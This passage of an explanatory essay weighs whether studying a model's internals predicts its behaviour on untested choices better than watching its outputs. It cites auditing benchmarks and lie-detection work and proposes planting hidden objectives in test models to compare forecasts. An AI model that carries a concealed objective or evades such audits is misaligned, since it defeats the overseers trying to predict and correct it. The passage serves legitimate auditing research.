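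Lee and colleagues suggest that researchers could also use internal evidence to choose which tests to run. In their hypothetical example, nobody has yet thought of gender bias in machine translation. If researchers found that a model's representations of profession and gender were entangled, they could predict that it would have trouble translating text about female doctors, even if the training data contained no female doctors. This would help in cases like that of the beetles on beer bottles, where nobody had a reason to ask how the beetles would respond to a bottle.

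Their own example also shows how the method can go wrong. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, a part of the network that responds to them could represent either "doctor" or "male". The two readings imply different translations for a sentence about a female doctor. Inspecting the network's parts then leaves the same ambiguity as observing its behaviour.

Sceptics can point out that the best forecast of the mouse's choices came from measuring mazes, and that the best tools in AuditBench worked through prompts. *The Story So Far*, a commentary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that maps of a model's features have generally failed to outperform simpler methods in practical work such as lie detection. The general claim that prediction is impossible without internals is too strong, since the three-distance formula predicted choices in new mazes better than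 both chance and a constant guess.

However, these successes come from cases where researchers could offer the option, or something very like it, as often as they wished. In such cases, they seem to have little reason to rely on an indirect forecast instead of watching what happens. With the power grid, both approaches have to extrapolate, one from the model's other choices and the other from its internal state on other inputs. The published comparisons give little evidence about which extrapolates better. A dated forecast made from a model's internals before release, and later checked against its behavior in use, would be more relevant, but developers do not appear to have published a clear example.

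An experiment could partly test whether examining a model's internals helps predict how it will respond to a new kind of option. Researchers could plant different objectives in a few dozen models, taking the precautions that Wang and colleagues recommend, and ensure that no one offers those models one kind of option, such as a budget to spend, before the test. One group of forecasters would study only the models' answers to other prompts, and another would also examine their internals. Both would write down how they expected each model to spend the money before the researchers handed out the budgets. If the second group's predictions were clearly better, that would be good evidence that examining internals helps. The budgets would have to be small, though, and a model that behaves differently with large ones could still surprise both groups.
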